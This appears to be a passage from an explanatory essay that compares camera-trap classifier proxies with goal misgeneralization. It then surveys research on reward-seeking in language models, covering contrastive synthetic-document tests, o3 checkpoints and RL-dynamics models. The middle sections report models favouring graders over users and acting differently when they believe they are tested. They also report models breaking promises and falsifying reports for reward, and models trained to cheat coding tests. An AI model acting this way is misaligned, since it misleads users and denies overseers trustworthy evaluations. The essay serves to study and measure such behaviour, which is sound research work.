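The main argument against saying that the classifier has a proxy objective is that it does not pursue anything. If an obstacle blocks the CoinRun agent's path, the agent gets round it and continues to the right. People describe the agent as having an aim because its moves change with the circumstances while its destination stays the same. A classifier only calculates one answer for each picture. It cannot bring about more pictures of palms, and nothing in its training rewards doing so.

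A second objection is that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's abilities carry over to the new setting. Suppose an agent plays 100 levels with the coin moved from its usual place. It collects the coin in 30, runs past it to the end in 50 and dies in 20. The 50 runs past the coin suggest a wrong aim, and the 20 deaths show a lack of skill. Watching the runs distinguishes these two kinds of failure, which the 30% score lumps together.

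The causes of a camera-trap classifier's errors are harder to identify. When a network labels a bobcat as a cat at a new site, it may have relied on the scene, or it may be unable to tell the two animals apart in that light. In the Caltech study, error more than doubled at new sites even on images cropped to the animal, so much of the increase may have come from failure to recognise the animal. Pasting the same bobcat onto several scenes would show whether the network could recognise it against any of them.

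In CoinRun, the standard agent did 3.63% better than a comparison, but this doesn't necessarily mean it had learned something about the coin. According to the paper, avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck could explain the difference, because an agent that survives longer will run into more coins by accident.

On balance, the classifier's failure is closely related to goal misgeneralization but not an instance of it. The camera-trap record is good evidence about how a proxy passes ordinary tests and how researchers can expose it, but much weaker evidence about what a system with the wrong goal would do, because a classifier never acts on its answer.

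### What carries over, and what camera traps make easier

As with the porcupines at Gorongosa, the CoinRun agent's good score under the training conditions said little about which rule it had learned.

Testing a system in new conditions is informative only if the proxy and the target would produce different results there. A developer therefore has to ask what else the system could have learned that would earn the same score, and then look for conditions that would reveal the difference.

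Changing only the suspected cue also helps. Moving the coin changed nothing else in the game, much as the chimpanzee study used footage of the same place with and without an ape.

Camera traps make these experiments unusually easy, partly because people can check the labels. A zoologist can look at a picture to see whether the animal is a porcupine, and another zoologist can check that judgment. By contrast, nobody can tell what aim produced a language model's answer just by looking at the answer.

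The cue is also usually something people can name, such as palms, snow or a printed strip, and they can point to it, cover it or replace it. An aim such as "get a high score from whatever is checking my work", however, has no location in the input, and researchers' description of it may not match anything the model represents.

A camera-trap project can test its classifier at a new site fairly cheaply by putting up another camera. Simulated agents can also be tested easily in new settings. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 environments outside their training. For a system that controls valuable equipment, however, the most important setting may be one where nobody is checking and mistakes are costly, and developers can't safely test the system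 there a few hundred times.

A camera-trap classifier's answer depends on the pixels, and it has no representation of an examiner, so being tested doesn't change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues show that language models can behave differently because they are being tested. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. In another, a model's written reasoning favoured the users because graders would reward that choice. A tester who looked only at the answers would have concluded that both models put users first.

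### A test that sets the grader against other people

In their study, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for misaligned behaviour, try to get around these difficulties. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. If it rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developers' intentions can behave identically, just as an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can behave identically when the coin is always at the end.

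To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented a new preference as a fact. They then gave the models ordinary tasks without mentioning the preference. Stating it in the prompt would have been simplest, but the models might have treated the statement as false or identified the prompt as a test.

Changing one belief wasn't enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code, and it starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this second kind of reasoning in early experiments. Their solution was to give the grader and another authority opposite preferences, then train a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed:

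gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants double and users want single − rate of double quotes when the grader wants single and users want double

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The choice of quotation marks was one of three coding style choices, none of which had a correct answer. The other authorities were the company's leadership and a fictional European Union law, which served as a control that models had little reason to follow.

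#### Checking the test on known aims

Since nobody knows the true aim of an ordinary model, the researchers built three with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked less well for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

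The original model already favoured the grader, and training it to please users weakened that preference without fully reversing it. A single gap is therefore a doubtful measure of a model's objective. Comparing the gap before and after a change in training is more reliable.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of the three style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that this difference matches Redwood's view of how strongly each model had taken up cheating.

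#### Promises and the grader

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a run that trained it for capabilities without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other set swapped these criteria.

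| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column is calculated from the two rates and can be compared with the effect of swapping a background. In the invented palm example, moving an animal from open ground to palms multiplied the odds of "porcupine" by 81. Here, reversing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one.

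Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty had a general effect, so it makes sense to compare the two versions with each other instead of with the original model. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second task, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports.

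For the style choices, the team compared four checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew during training, while the gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little. Those other gaps serve as a control, because they should have changed more if later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The evidence for the increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

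These results come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, and the checkpoints aren't the publicly released version of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. The attempt found no such effect. This doesn't refute the o3 finding, because the training differed, but it weakens the case that such training automatically increases reward-seeking.

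### When more variety may not help

More varied training weakened the proxy in CoinRun, and more cameras should weaken accidental links between species and scenery. Recent work on reinforcement learning gives a reason to be careful about recommending variety for every kind of proxy.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduce a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. They argue that measuring the pressures behind these changes would give researchers a shared way to test arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

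*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates one way for a trait to spread. In a small simulation, each possible answer had a fixed trait, and the reward depended on the answer's quality and not on the trait itself. Traits that tended to accompany good answers still became more common. The Price equation, originally a description of evolution, tracked the change closely. If training multiplied the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, the equation would be

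change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that those answers succeed 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. The average reward is 0.62 and the covariance is 0.10 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.62 = 0.018. The share of answers that involve this reasoning rises by 0.018 / 0.62, or about 2.9 points, to 12.9%. If no answers involved it to begin with, the share would stay at zero.

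#### Local habits and general strategies

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simplified model of the process, offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

expected reward = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the chance that it reasons about reward, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If a is higher than b, training raises p. But training also improves the local skills, and if b catches up quickly, reasoning about reward may remain rare.

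Adding more environments can change which of these happens first. Suppose there is enough compute for 1,000 rounds of practice. With one environment, the local skill gets all 1,000 rounds. With 100 environments, each local skill gets only ten, while a strategy that transfers perfectly can still benefit from all 1,000. So in the essay's model, reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting share if there are enough environments. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the AI an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do.

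The argument is a reason to think that a general strategy might beat local habits, but not that reward-seeking would beat a sincere attempt to do what the user asked, which also works across environments. Variety in the training environments favours neither strategy as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reward-seeking earns more wherever the grader makes a mistake that a model can anticipate. Højmark and colleagues also warn that broadening the training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that predicts the grader correctly also gets high reward in the new environments.

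Their o3 results fit the essay's hypothesis but don't test it, because the checkpoints were trained for different lengths of time and the team did not vary the number of environments. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model with the same amount of compute, some on few environments and others on many, and then measure the gap in each group.

Moving the coin in CoinRun breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level, but adding another coding task with the same kind of grader leaves good work linked to a high score.

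Camera-trap classifiers also have a proxy of this second kind, because they learn from the labels people give pictures, which can differ from the animals actually in them. If volunteers at every site overlook small rodents in night-time pictures and label those pictures "empty", a classifier scores better by doing the same. Adding pictures from a hundred more cameras, labelled by the same volunteers, would only reinforce the mistake. The classifier's developers might find it by brightening a sample of the pictures and having them relabelled.
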